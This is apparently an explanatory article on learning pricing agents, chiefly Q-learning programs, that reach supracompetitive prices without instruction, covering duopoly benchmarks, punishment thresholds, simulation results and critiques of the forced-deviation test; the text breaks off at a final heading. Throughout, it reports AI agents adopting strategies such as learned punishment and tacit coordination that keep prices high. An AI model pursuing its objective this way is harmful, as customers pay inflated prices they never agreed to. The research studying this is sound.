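# Harmful strategies that learning agents adopt without anyone intending them

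## Principals, learning agents and competitive prices

A learning agent is a program that improves at a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Firms use such programs to set prices, bid in advertising auctions and trade securities. Sometimes an agent settles on behaviour that harms people outside the firm, although nobody programmed or asked for it. Researchers have studied this most closely in pricing, where programs have learned to keep prices high.

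In the basic case, two competing firms each let a program set their prices, with the sole instruction to earn as much profit as possible over time. The firms do not talk to each other and the programs exchange no messages. After many rounds of adjustment, both programs charge customers well above the price that competition would normally produce. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports this outcome in computer simulations. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* contrasts it with older price-fixing, in which two merchants meet in a tavern and plan to raise their prices together. US law has banned such deals for more than a century, but the programs raise prices without making one.

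### Who acts for whom

A principal is the person or firm that an agent acts for and that sets the agent's objective. Here each firm is a principal and its pricing program is its agent. A third party is anyone the agent affects other than its principal and its developer. Customers are third parties, and by this definition so is the rival firm, though it gains from the high prices.

*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that computer scientists' concept of an agent tends to involve only the agent and the programmer or user who supplies the objective, whereas the law of agency deals with principal, agent and third party together. The narrower concept suits many engineering problems, but in pricing it overlooks the customers who bear the cost, because an instruction to maximise profit contains no term for their losses.

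*Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that both the economic theory of principals and agents and the common law of agency developed around human beings. A human sales manager told to "raise our profits" has some knowledge of the law and some fear of breaking it, while a simple pricing program has only the profit figure. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) observes that even an agent with detailed instructions may act in ways its principal did not expect, because it has to interpret them. The pricing case is stranger because the program follows its instruction exactly, but by a method its principal did not expect.

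Such a method is an emergent strategy, meaning a pattern of behaviour that arises from learning or interaction and that nobody wrote or requested. What one program learns depends on what the other is doing at the time, and the other is learning too. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, remark that the joint behaviour of several learners often becomes hard to analyse or predict, even when the learners and the market are simple. An emergent strategy can also be harmless, as when two programs arrive at low prices by trial and error.

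### Learning by trial and error

The pricing programs in the basic case use reinforcement learning, which means they learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. In each period, the program receives a description of the current situation, called the state. In the simplest pricing experiments, the state is the prices both firms charged in the previous period. The program then takes an action by choosing a price from a fixed list. Customers buy or stay away, and the program receives the firm's profit for that period as its reward.

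The rule by which the program picks an action in each state is its policy, which economists call a strategy (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2025, *Learning to Charge More*). If each of two sellers can choose among 15 prices, there are 15 × 15 = 225 possible states, one for each pair of prices the firms might have charged last time, and a policy lists a price for each state. The policy can therefore be conditional, with a high price for the state "both of us charged a high price" and a low price for the state "my rival has just undercut me". The program can learn these pairings by trial and error, without anyone writing them in.

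To fill them in well, the program must explore, which means sometimes trying a price that does not look best on the evidence so far. Exploration costs money when an experiment turns out badly, but a program that never explores may never discover a better price. Designers therefore usually start with a lot of random choice and reduce it over time. Learning is harder with two learners because each program's experiments change the profits from which the other is learning. Switching learning off freezes the policy, so the program still reacts to prices but follows a fixed rule.

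The program's aim is total reward over time, so an action with a poor immediate result can still be the right one. A discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts, so one unit of profit in the next period is worth δ units today. Nisan and Zerah attribute the high prices to this foresight. They consider Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of the estimated long-run value of each action in each state. Such a program can learn that a price cut raises profit today but leads to a state in which both sellers charge little, and then avoid the cut. A learner that considered only the current period's profit would not have this reason to avoid it.

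### A market with two sellers

To say that a price is too high, one needs a benchmark. Calvano and colleagues used a small model market that many later researchers adopted, and its benchmarks recur throughout the literature. Two firms sell similar but not identical products. Each customer buys from one of them or buys nothing. If firm i charges the price p_i, its share of all potential customers is

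q_i = exp((a − p_i)/m) / (exp((a − p_1)/m) + exp((a − p_2)/m) + 1)

Economists call this logit demand. The number a measures the quality of the products, and the 1 at the end of the denominator represents the option of buying nothing. The number m measures how different the products seem to customers. When m is smaller, a small price difference makes more customers switch. The standard values are a = 2 and m = 0.25, and each unit costs 1 to make. A firm's profit per period is its margin times its share, (p_i − 1) × q_i.

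The competitive price, or Nash price, is the price at which no seller gains by changing its own price in a single round. A seller that raises its price slightly earns more on each unit but loses some customers. Under logit demand, these effects cancel when the margin equals m/(1 − q), where q is the seller's own share. With two identical sellers and m = 0.25, the competitive price is about 1.473. Each seller then has 47.1 percent of the customers, a margin of 0.25/(1 − 0.471), or about 0.473, and a profit of about 0.223.

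The monopoly price maximises the sellers' joint profit. The formula is the same except that the sellers' combined share replaces the individual share, because a price rise loses the pair only the customers who stop buying altogether, not those who switch from one seller to the other. This gives a price of about 1.925 and a profit of about 0.337 per firm. Nisan and Zerah show that if customers did not have the option of buying nothing, the monopoly price would have no upper limit, while the competitive price would stay finite. With the values used here, the competitive price would then be 1.50.

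| Situation | Price | Share of customers per seller | Profit per seller | Customers who buy nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price | 1.473 | 47.1% | 0.223 | 5.7% |
| Both charge the monopoly price | 1.925 | 36.5% | 0.337 | 27.0% |
| One undercuts a rival at the monopoly price | 1.662 against 1.925 | 62.2% against 21.7% | 0.412 against 0.201 | 16.1% |

Any price above 1.473 is supracompetitive in this market. Researchers place an outcome between the two benchmarks on a scale that they apply either to profits or to prices:

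profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

collusion index = (average price − competitive price) / (monopoly price − competitive price)

Some authors call the profit gain the "collusion index". On both scales 0 is the competitive outcome and 1 is the monopoly outcome, but the values in between can differ a good deal. If both sellers charge 1.70, the price-based collusion index is (1.70 − 1.473)/(1.925 − 1.473), or about 0.50. Each seller earns about 0.304, so the profit gain is (0.304 − 0.223)/(0.337 − 0.223), or about 0.71. The profit gain is higher because profit rises steeply just above the competitive price and flattens out near the monopoly price.

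Above the monopoly price, the profit gain falls while the collusion index keeps rising. At a price of 2.40, so many customers stay away that each seller earns only 0.201. The profit gain is then about −0.19, which on its own could suggest a price war, but the collusion index is about 2.05. Lee (2026) reports both measures for this reason in *Who Leads and Who Collects*.

### Why a seller might not undercut

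In a single round, the monopoly price is unstable. If the rival charges 1.925, a seller does best to drop to about 1.662. That price attracts 62 percent of the customers and raises the seller's profit from 0.337 to 0.412, while the rival's falls to 0.201. The rival has the same incentive to undercut, and undercutting stops being profitable only at 1.473. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) find the same ordering of payoffs in a related model in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. A seller earns the most by undercutting a cooperative rival, less when both keep prices high, less still when they compete, and the least when its rival undercuts it.

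When sellers compete repeatedly, each has to consider how its rivals may respond later to a price cut today. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission by Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), sets out the standard argument that sellers can keep prices up if each expects a price cut to bring retaliation that costs more than the cut earns. "Tacit" means that the sellers need not communicate. Ivaldi and colleagues stress that this need not be collusion in the legal sense, which would require some form of agreement.

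The simplest punishment scheme is permanent. Both sellers charge the monopoly price until one of them departs from it, and from then on both charge the competitive price for ever. Economists call this a grim trigger strategy, and the usual reference is Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*. A seller that sticks to the high price earns the monopoly profit in every period, a stream worth (monopoly profit)/(1 − δ) today. A seller that cheats earns the deviation profit once and the competitive profit ever after, which is worth (deviation profit) + δ × (competitive profit)/(1 − δ). Sticking pays at least as well as cheating when

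δ ≥ (deviation profit − monopoly profit) / (deviation profit − competitive profit)

With an extra decimal place to limit rounding error, the right-hand side is (0.4117 − 0.3375)/(0.4117 − 0.2229) = 0.0742/0.1888, or about 0.39. Calvano and colleagues put the figure at about 40 percent.

This threshold is easy to meet. If the discount factor reflects only an interest rate, a value of 0.39 corresponds to interest of more than 150 percent per pricing period, far above what a firm that changes its prices daily would face. At δ = 0.95, the value in the main simulations of Calvano and colleagues, sticking to the monopoly price is worth about 6.75 and cheating about 4.65.

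Punishment also has to be credible. According to Ivaldi and colleagues, the loss must be large enough to deter cheating, and the other seller must find it worthwhile to carry out the punishment once the cheating has happened. A return to the competitive price of 1.473 is credible because that price is by definition the best response to a rival who charges it. Chica and colleagues prove that grim trigger strategies are an equilibrium after every possible history of prices, provided that firms are patient enough. Naive collusion, their term for firms charging the high price whatever the others do, is generally not an equilibrium, because a rival could undercut such a firm forever without being punished.

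The punishment can also be brief. In this market, one period at the competitive price costs each seller 0.1146 in profit, while cheating once gains a seller 0.0742. A single period of retaliation, followed by a return to the monopoly price, is therefore enough to deter cheating once δ reaches about 0.65. Two programs could keep prices high with price wars so short that an outside observer might easily miss them.

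The threshold depends on the market. Ivaldi and colleagues consider identical products, where the slightest undercutting captures every customer and competition drives profit to zero. The threshold then rises from 1/2 with two sellers to 2/3 with three, because each seller has a smaller share to protect and more customers to gain. Product differentiation weakens both the temptation to undercut and the punishment for it, and in the logit duopoly the threshold is lower than with identical products. Lee keeps the same demand but uses four sellers, which moves the competitive price to 1.33 and the monopoly price to 2.05. The threshold discount factor under permanent punishment is then about 0.56.

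The threshold also depends on how quickly sellers detect cheating. If a cheat in the duopoly could earn extra profit for two periods before the rival noticed, the threshold would rise from 0.39 to about 0.63. Every seller must meet the threshold, so one sufficiently impatient firm can spoil the arrangement for a patient one. Keppo and colleagues include this effect in their model.

These results show that high prices can be stable, but not that they will occur. At δ = 0.95, charging the monopoly price in every round is an equilibrium of the repeated game, but so is charging 1.473 or any price in between. Ivaldi and colleagues concede that theory identifies the possible equilibria without predicting which one an industry will reach. Farrell argues in *Oligopoly Problem Trigger Strategies and Coordinated Effects* that repeated-game theory explains how firms stick to a common understanding and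 enforce it, but assumes that the understanding already exists. Human managers might reach one by talking. Two programs that start with random prices and cannot communicate would have to find both the high price and the punishment that protects it by chance, and the arithmetic does not guarantee that they will.

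## How pricing agents learn high prices without instruction

In simulations, two pricing programs that start with random prices often end up charging high ones. Most of the evidence comes from Q-learning, an algorithm simple enough to follow by hand.

### One update at a time

In a Q-learning program's table, which has a row for each state s and a column for each price a, the entry Q(s, a) estimates the firm's total discounted profit if the program charges a in state s and then, in every later period, the best price it has found so far. At the end of each period the program revises a single entry, the one for the state it was in and the price it charged:

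Q(s, a) = (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [profit + δ max Q(s′, a′)]

The Q(s, a) on the right is the old estimate. The bracket holds the new estimate, which is this period's profit plus the discounted value of the next state, s′. The program uses the highest entry in the row for s′ as that value. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves from the old estimate towards the new one.

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, let each seller choose only between the competitive price and the monopoly price. Each seller earns 0.3375 if both charge the high price and 0.2229 if both charge the low one. If they differ, the cheaper seller earns 0.3679 and the more expensive one 0.1180. With four states and two prices, the table has eight entries. Each entry starts as the average profit from that price against a rival that picks at random, divided by 1 − δ to turn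 it into a total over time. With δ = 0.95, the low price starts with a higher value than the high price in every row, 5.908 compared with 4.555.

Suppose both sellers charged the high price last time and, by chance, both try it again. The program earns 0.3375 and stays in the same state, whose highest entry is 5.908. The new estimate is 0.3375 + 0.95 × 5.908 = 5.950. With α = 0.15, the entry for the high price rises from 4.555 to 0.85 × 4.555 + 0.15 × 5.950 = 4.764, still well below 5.908. If nothing else in the table changed, the entry for the high price would need 22 such updates to become the highest in this state.

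While the rival picks at random, half of the program's high prices meet a low one and earn only 0.1180. The high-price entry therefore tends towards about 5.84, just below the low price's 5.908, however long the program continues. Once both programs explore less, they mostly charge the low price against each other and earn 0.2229 a period, so the value of doing so falls towards 0.2229/0.05, or 4.46. A lasting high price would be worth 6.75. If both programs then happen to try the high price together several times in a row, its entry can rise above the low price's. As den Boer and colleagues explain, this has to happen in both tables at about the same time. Otherwise the program that has switched keeps earning 0.1180 against the one that has not, and soon switches back.

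### What the designers fixed and what they left open

Most later work starts from an experiment by Calvano and colleagues, which used 15 prices instead of two. They fixed each program's reward as its own firm's profit and its state as the two prices from the previous period. The prices ran in equal steps from 1.43, slightly below the competitive price, to 1.97, slightly above the monopoly price. Both programs had the same costs, discount factor, learning rate and starting table, and they set their prices simultaneously. In period t, each program chose a random price with probability e^(−βt), so its choices were all random at first and less often random later. At β = 0.00001, a program still chose at random 37 percent of the time after 100,000 periods, and less than 1 percent of the time after 500,000.

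The programs had to learn what price to charge in each of the 225 states. There are 15^225 possible policies. The code contained no target price, no reward for the rival's profit and no rule for responding to a price cut, and the programs did not have the demand formula.

Nobody instructed the programs to charge high prices, but Den Boer and colleagues object to calling the result "autonomous". The researchers needed the demand formula to compute the price list and the starting table, which a real firm could not do. This is a fair correction to the claim that the programs had no prior knowledge of their market. Den Boer and colleagues also argue that any collusion is pre-programmed, because a memory of past prices combined with fading exploration makes collusive policies available from the outset. "Pre-programmed" is too strong, because the design allows high prices but does not dictate them.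 The same code learns to price almost competitively when its discount factor is low.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of α and β, using 100 values of each. They treated a session as converged once neither program had changed its preferred price in any state for 100,000 consecutive periods, and stopped any session that reached a billion periods. Nearly all sessions converged. Convergence took about 400,000 periods where exploration faded fastest, several million where it faded slowest, and 850,000 on average at the middle of the grid.

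Average profit gains lay between 70 and 90 percent across the whole grid. In the setting examined most closely, with α = 0.15 and β = 0.000004, the average was 85 percent. If both sellers charged the same price, a gain of that size would mean a price of about 1.77, or 20 percent above the competitive level. The two programs settled on one common price in only 28 percent of sessions and on two different constant prices in 37 percent. In the rest, prices cycled, usually with a period of two. The programs and the market were the same in every session, so these differences arose from chance events in the programs' shared history.

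The researchers then changed one feature of this setting at a time:

| Change | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| None (two sellers, δ = 0.95) | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| Discount factor of 0.35 | 16% |
| One seller's unit cost falls from 1 to 0.5 | 76% |
| Large random shifts in demand | 70% |
| A further seller enters and leaves at random | below 60% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |

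The most informative programs are the short-sighted ones, whose discount factor of 0.35 is just below the threshold of about 0.39 needed for the threat of permanent punishment to sustain high prices. Their remaining gain of 16 percent is close to the 12 percent that sellers would earn by charging the nearest listed price above the competitive one. The gain rose slightly again at even lower discount factors, which Calvano and colleagues attribute to a side effect of the discount factor on the speed of updating. Programs without any memory of past prices also ended close to the competitive outcome. The high prices therefore seem to depend on foresight and on reactions to the rival. Calvano and colleagues attribute them to learned punishment, which they tested by forcing one program to cut its price.

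Additional sellers lower the profit gain but do not eliminate it. They also make learning harder, because the table grows from 3,375 entries with two sellers to about 50,000 with three and more than 750,000 with four. When the researchers gave three programs more time to explore, the gain rose from 64 to about 75 percent. An older survey of laboratory experiments with human subjects, which Calvano and colleagues quote, found that tacit collusion was rare with three sellers and almost absent with four. However, some more recent experiments have found groups of three or four people coordinating about as well as the programs.

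### Taking turns and learning faster

Real sellers seldom change their prices at the same moment, so Klein (2020), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, had two Q-learning programs take turns setting prices, with each price lasting two periods. The products were identical, production cost nothing and the cheaper seller served the whole market. A program's state was its rival's current price, so with seven possible prices its Q-table had only 49 entries. Each update had to include two periods of profit, because a program kept its price while its rival moved.

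After 500,000 periods, 667 of Klein's 1,000 runs had reached an outcome in which profits exceeded the competitive benchmark and neither program could gain by changing its policy. In 241 of these, the programs earned the highest possible joint profit. With 25 prices instead of seven, such stable outcomes almost disappeared. Instead, the programs followed a pattern economists call an Edgeworth cycle, undercutting each other in small steps until one jumped back to a high price and the undercutting resumed. Average profits stayed above the benchmark, but the programs shared them unequally because the same one always made the jump and its rival benefited.

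Q-learning is slow because it updates only one entry in its table each period. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with neural networks, so a profit observed at one price also shifts the estimates for nearby prices. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested one such method, soft actor-critic, in the duopoly that Calvano and colleagues used. One network estimates the value of each price in each state, and another chooses a price from a continuous range. The method can also learn to explore more in states where its estimates are poor, whereas the Q-learning programs explored at the same rate in every state.

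Frick ran 100 simulations of 50,000 periods. Prices first fell towards the competitive level and then climbed, as they had with Q-learning. Final profit gains ranged from 10 to 60 percent, with a mean of about 30 percent. That mean is much lower than the earlier 85 percent, and lower even than what sellers would earn by picking prices at random from the permitted range, which Frick puts at 40 percent and den Boer and colleagues put at about 50 percent for the list of 15 prices. In roughly a third of Frick's tests, a forced price cut was unprofitable, so some of the programs had learned more than a habit of charging high prices, but many had not.

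Other algorithms give different results. Proximal policy optimisation, another deep learning method, reached profit gains above 80 percent in about 5,000 periods in Frick's trials, but it did so by charging high prices whatever the rival did. Den Boer and colleagues cite work by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes in which programs also updated the entries for prices they had not charged, by working out what those prices would have earned. This faster learning led to competitive prices. Learning speed alone therefore does not determine the outcome, and predicting what a pricing program will do requires knowing which algorithm it runs.

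### Whether learning takes too long to matter

Den Boer and colleagues doubt that a firm would ever benefit from what Q-learning eventually learns. With a discount factor of δ = 0.95, one unit of profit 165 periods from now is worth about 0.0002 today. They calculate that profits after period 165 make up less than 0.1 percent of the discounted total the program is supposed to maximise, yet Q-learning takes at least 400,000 periods to converge. On average, the program picks its price at random in more than 164 of the first 165 periods. It still earns more than the competitive profit in those periods, 0.280 against 0.223 per period, but only because most of the prices on its list are above the competitive price. If the list were centred on the competitive price, random pricing would earn 22 to 26 percent less than the competitive profit.

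They also show that the delay is hard to remove. In the two-price market, the programs mostly reached high prices through a policy that charges the high price after both sellers have charged the same price, and the low price otherwise. This policy cannot be stable until exploration has fallen below 29 percent, which happened around period 12,300 in their main simulations. Making exploration fade faster makes this happen sooner but leaves too little experimentation afterwards. When exploration faded ten times as fast, the share of runs that ended in collusive policies fell from 46 to 16 percent, and at a hundred times the speed it fell to 1 percent.

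A discount factor of δ = 0.95 may be unrealistically low, but raising it does not help Q-learning agents learn to collude. A seller that reprices daily and faces an annual interest rate of 3.7 percent would have a discount factor of 0.9999, which extends the horizon from 165 periods to about 84,500. In the two-price market, however, the share of collusive outcomes fell towards zero as δ approached 1. Calendar time is also a better yardstick than the discount factor, and 850,000 one-hour periods amount to 97 years.

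Frick's results partly weaken this objection. They show that the extreme delay is specific to the table-based method and that a program can learn punishing responses in 50,000 periods. With hourly pricing, that is still about six years, after which the average firm in Frick's simulations would earn no more than it could have by setting prices at random.

Firms could also train their programs in advance. Calvano and colleagues tested this by separating pairs of programs that had converged and matching each program with a new partner. The profit gain dropped from 85 to about 20 percent, so most of what a program had learned applied only to its old partner. The gain then recovered to somewhat below its earlier level in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Den Boer and colleagues object that a firm cannot learn how its customers respond to prices without selling to them.

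Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, took advance training much further. They trained 500 pairs of Q-learning programs, then had programs from different pairs play each other for 10,000 rounds, which is about three months if sellers reprice every 15 minutes. When both firms had costs of 1, the strategies that made sense for both produced profit gains of about 50 to 70 percent. This is the strongest answer so far to the objection about time, but it assumes that training is free and that the training market has the same costs and product qualities as the real one. It also leaves the objection about unknown customers unanswered.

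### Two copies of the same program

In the original experiment, both firms run the same algorithm with the same settings, price list and starting table, and both switch it on in the same period. Den Boer and colleagues question why independent firms would do this, and write in the later journal version of *Artificial Collusion* that this much synchronisation suggests the need for an explicit cartel agreement. If they are right, the simulations already include the coordination they were meant to explain.

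Some of the shared settings matter little. Klein obtained similar results when the two programs had different learning rates, and den Boer and colleagues themselves expect the same outcome when α and β are chosen independently for each program within natural bounds. Calvano and colleagues tried several other starting tables, including one based on a rival that always charges roughly the competitive price, and the profit gain stayed well above 70 percent.

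Luo and colleagues address the objection more directly, since their programs had trained separately and firms could choose different policies and learning rates. The programs still reached high prices when costs were equal. Pairs that had trained together did better, with profit gains above 80 percent after little or no further learning, so training together helps but is not necessary.

The high prices did not last when one seller's unit cost was 1 and the other's was 0.8. Calvano and colleagues had found a profit gain of 76 percent with a much larger difference in costs, but they had given both firms the same algorithm and settings. In the study by Luo and colleagues, each firm chose the policy that suited it, and the cheaper producer did best with policies that had learned little cooperation during training. The 2026 evidence therefore weakens the objection for similar firms but strengthens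 it for dissimilar ones. Many real competitors have different costs, so this is a serious limitation.

Pairings of entirely different algorithms also look less stable. Luo and colleagues trained some programs with an upper-confidence-bound method, which favours prices whose value is still uncertain. These programs colluded more than the Q-learners overall. But the most profitable choice against most of them was a Q-learning program that started from a random table, so a rival could exploit a firm that used the more collusive algorithm.

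### Whether a firm would choose such an algorithm

Even if two Q-learning programs would raise prices together, each firm might earn more by installing something else. Den Boer and colleagues tested this with Exp3, a well-known learning rule that keeps a score for each price and charges high-scoring prices more often. It ignores the rival's past prices. It also comes with a mathematical guarantee that its expected total profit will not fall far short of what the best single fixed price would have earned. The table shows a firm's total discounted profit at δ = 0.9999, on a scale where 0 is the competitive and 1 the monopoly level:

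| The firm's own algorithm | Rival uses Q-learning | Rival uses Exp3 |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Exp3 | 0.62 | 0.37 |

A firm earns more with Exp3 than with Q-learning, whichever algorithm its rival uses. Two self-interested firms would therefore both choose Exp3, although each would earn more if both used Q-learning. The choice of algorithm is a prisoner's dilemma, like the choice of price in a single round.

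The comparison doesn't show how Exp3 would do against a fully trained Q-learning program, because it covers only the first 84,500 or so periods. At the exploration rate that den Boer and colleagues used, a Q-learning program still picks its price at random 71 percent of the time by the end of those periods, so Exp3 was beating a program that had barely begun to use what it had learned.

Luo and colleagues studied a game in which firms choose among pricing policies that have already been trained. They sorted the policies by how well each had cooperated with its training partner and how well it held up against an opponent designed to exploit it. Each firm chose a type of policy and how fast it would keep learning, which gave ten options. The researchers simulated every pairing and looked for combinations in which neither firm would gain by switching.

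When both firms had costs of 1, one such combination was for both to choose cooperative but exploitable policies and let them learn quickly. Fast learning protected the firms because a program that adapts at once is not exploited for long. The profit gain was about 70 percent. In another equilibrium, firms randomised between these policies and more robust ones, for a gain of about 50 percent. Profit gains were lower when both firms had costs of 0.8, which made undercutting more attractive, and when the programs started with pessimistic estimates of the returns from cooperation. Choosing a program that leads to high prices can therefore be rational. This weakens the third objection considerably, but only for the options the researchers offered, which did not include Exp3.

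*Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) reaches a related conclusion about programs that cannot sustain high prices in the long run. In its model, each of two firms can charge a high or a low price, and its program steadily shifts towards whichever earns more at that moment. Since the low price always earns more, both programs end up charging it. The firms choose only how fast their programs learn, and they count all the profit they make while prices fall.

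A faster program is always better for a firm if switching to the low price gains more against a rival charging the high price than against one charging the low price. In the opposite case, a program that moves quickly to the low price also makes its rival come down sooner, which shortens the period in which both earn good margins. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that moderate speeds can then be an equilibrium, in which both firms deliberately choose slower programs. In the two-price market of den Boer and colleagues, switching to the low price gains more against a rival with the low price (0.2229 − 0.1180 = 0.105) than against a rival with the high one (0.3679 − 0.3375 = 0.030). The equilibrium also depends on other conditions, including where prices start. The model assumes that programs initially tend to charge the high price, so it can explain why firms might let prices fall slowly,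 but not how their programs would raise them.

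## When high prices count as collusion

Economists use "collusion" broadly to mean that sellers' prices stay well above the competitive level for any reason, and narrowly to mean that a punishment scheme keeps them there. *A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly* (Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria, 2025) observes that machine-learning researchers often use the word in the broad sense, while economic theory reserves it for the narrow one.

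Calvano and colleagues take the narrow definition from the economist Joseph Harrington, who describes collusion as a "reward-punishment scheme" that gives firms a reason to price above the competitive level. Pai and colleagues trace the idea to George Stigler, who argued in 1964 that the main problem for colluding firms is to deter price cuts. A seller can deter cuts only if its price depends on its rivals' past prices, so a policy that ignores past prices cannot be collusive in this sense.

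Den Boer and colleagues give a simple case in which the definitions disagree. If both sellers charge the monopoly price whatever the other does, their profit gain is 1, the highest possible, but neither would punish the other for cutting its price. Customers pay monopoly prices only because neither seller has noticed that it could earn more by undercutting the other.

Something similar may have happened in an early experiment by the computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak (2008). Their Q-learning programs chose quantities instead of prices. The programs held back output, which raises prices, and Waltman and Kaymak called this collusion. But short-sighted programs with no memory held back even more, although they could not punish one another. Calvano and colleagues suspect that those programs had failed to learn the best strategy.

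The definitions also suggest different remedies. If high prices are a mistake, a firm with better software can undercut its rival and take its customers, so the problem may correct itself. Calvano and colleagues expect firms to drop programs that optimise badly. If punishment sustains the prices, undercutting is unprofitable and no firm has a reason to change its program, so a remedy would have to remove the punishment. Customers lose the same amount in every case, so someone who cares only about the outcome can accept any measure that lowers prices, including a change in how the programs learn.

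### The forced-deviation test

Calvano and colleagues tested whether their programs had learned a punishment scheme. Once both programs had settled, they forced one to cut its price for a single period, to the price that would earn the most against the rival's current price. From the next period on, both programs followed their learned policies again.

When two sellers have settled at 1.78, the most common shared price, a cut to 1.62 raises the cheating seller's profit in that period from 0.323 to 0.355. In the next period, the rival drops its price by about 13 percent, to roughly 1.54, and the cheating seller's own policy sets a price just above that. The cheating seller then earns about 0.25, so it loses more than twice the 0.032 it gained. Prices take several more periods to recover.

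Over all 1,000 sessions, more than 95 percent of such cuts were unprofitable. They typically cost the cheating seller 3 to 4 percent of its discounted profit, and prices were usually back at their old level after five to seven periods. The rival's response hardly depended on the size of the cut. When the forced cut was small, both programs then charged even less than the cheating seller had. Calvano and colleagues argue that this overshoot points to punishment, because a system merely drifting back to its resting point would not produce it. Across different learning settings, harsher responses were correlated with higher profits, with a coefficient of 0.76.

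The case that the programs are colluding therefore rests on three claims: the rival is responding to cheating, prices recover because the programs resume cooperation, and cheating is unprofitable. Later researchers have challenged all three.

### The same response to a price rise

If the rival cuts its price to punish cheating, it should do so after the other program lowers its price, not after the other program raises it. Epivent and Lambin forced one program to raise its price instead and observed the same price war. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated this with 1,024 trained pairs. When one program jumped to the monopoly price, its rival cut its own price from about 1.78 to about 1.51 in 960 of the pairs, and then both prices returned to their earlier levels. A seller that raises its price loses customers to its rival, so the rival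 had no cheating to punish.

This finding weakens the claim but does not refute it. In theory, a scheme can set one exact price and respond to any departure from it, upward or downward, with low prices. As Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report, Epivent and Lambin accept that such a rule could be part of an equilibrium, but say it has no counterpart in documented human collusion. They also tried a price list below the competitive price, and the programs again responded to a rise towards the competitive level with a price war, which is hard to see as the defence of a cartel.

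### A pair that passes the test without an equilibrium

Den Boer and colleagues show that a forced cut can produce the full pattern even when the policies do not form an equilibrium. In their two-price market, suppose that both sellers charge the low price after seller A alone has undercut, and the high price in every other situation.

If a researcher forces A to undercut once, both agents charge the low price in the next period and return to the high price in the one after. A gains 0.030 from the cut and loses 0.115 from the response, so cheating is unprofitable if the discount factor is above about 0.27. But A never retaliates against B, so B could undercut A in every period and earn 0.368 instead of 0.338, even though the response to A's cut looks like a punishment followed by renewed cooperation.

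Forcing B to undercut as well would expose this pair. But with 15 prices, a policy has 225 entries, and a seller can combine its deviations in far more ways than one test can cover. In den Boer and colleagues' simulations with two prices, both sellers ended up charging the high price about 75 percent of the time. Yet fewer than half of the runs had reached an equilibrium that included punishment, so much of the overpricing had another cause.

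### High prices without any punishment

Several researchers have found that programs can reach high prices even when they cannot punish a rival. Asker and colleagues studied short-sighted programs that kept one estimate per price and did not record the rival's past behaviour. Prices ended up high when a program updated only the estimate for the price it had just charged.

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) explains why with a small example. Two sellers with no costs can each charge 0.5 or 2. If the lower price is p, customers buy 3 − p units in total, all from the cheaper seller or half from each if the prices are equal.

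| Prices | Profit of each seller |
|---|---|
| Both charge 2 | 1 |
| Both charge 0.5 | 0.625 |
| One charges 0.5, the other 2 | 1.25 for the cheaper seller, 0 for the other |

The low price earns more whatever the rival does. But suppose both programs have been charging 2 and estimate that it earns 1. If both switch to 0.5 at about the same time, each earns 0.625. Their estimate for 2 is still 1, because neither has charged it since the switch, so both go back to it. Neither has learned that undercutting earns 1.25, or that charging 2 against a cheaper rival earns nothing.

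The trap disappears if each program also calculates what the price it didn't charge would have earned. While both charge 2, each calculates that 0.5 would have earned 1.25, and switches. Once both charge 0.5, each calculates that 2 would have earned nothing, so its estimate for 2 falls towards zero and the price stays low. This explains why Asker and colleagues found competitive prices when programs update this way.

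Banchio and Mantegazza call the general effect spontaneous coupling. The programs experiment independently, but each program's profit depends on what both do, so their estimates rise and fall together. The paper's main example is a game in which two players each hold two dollars and can invest them in a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. Each player always earns more by keeping the money, but both earn more if both invest than if neither does.

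When both programs usually invest, occasional random choices raise the estimated value of keeping the money until one program switches to it. The other, now investing alone, does badly and soon switches too. Both programs' estimates for keeping the money then fall, while their estimates for investing hardly change because neither tries it often. Soon both invest again. A program that picks its action at random 10 percent of the time updates the estimate for its preferred action 19 times as often as the estimate for the other, and this imbalance keeps the cycle going.

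For programs that start with identical estimates, Banchio and Mantegazza prove that a cooperative outcome of this kind exists only if the share of random choices is below

1 − √((2 − g)/g)

At g = 1.8, the limit is about 67 percent, which is far more experimentation than designers normally allow. The paper also proves that if one action is best for each program whatever the others do, programs that update all their estimates at the same rate learn it.

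Hansen, Misra and Pai obtained high prices with upper-confidence-bound programs, which again had no way to punish a rival for cutting its price. According to Banchio and Mantegazza, these programs' price experiments become coordinated. If two sellers test a low price in the same periods, each learns what that price earns against another low price, but not what it would earn against a high one.

High prices alone therefore do not prove that sellers are punishing each other. Punishment may still have played a part in the original experiment, however. When Calvano and colleagues removed the programs' memory, prices ended close to the competitive level. Spontaneous coupling needs no memory, so something that depends on reactions to past prices must have added to the effect in their market. Banchio and Mantegazza call coupling a form of collusion even without punishment, because its results look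 the same as those of sellers who do punish.

### Why prices come back

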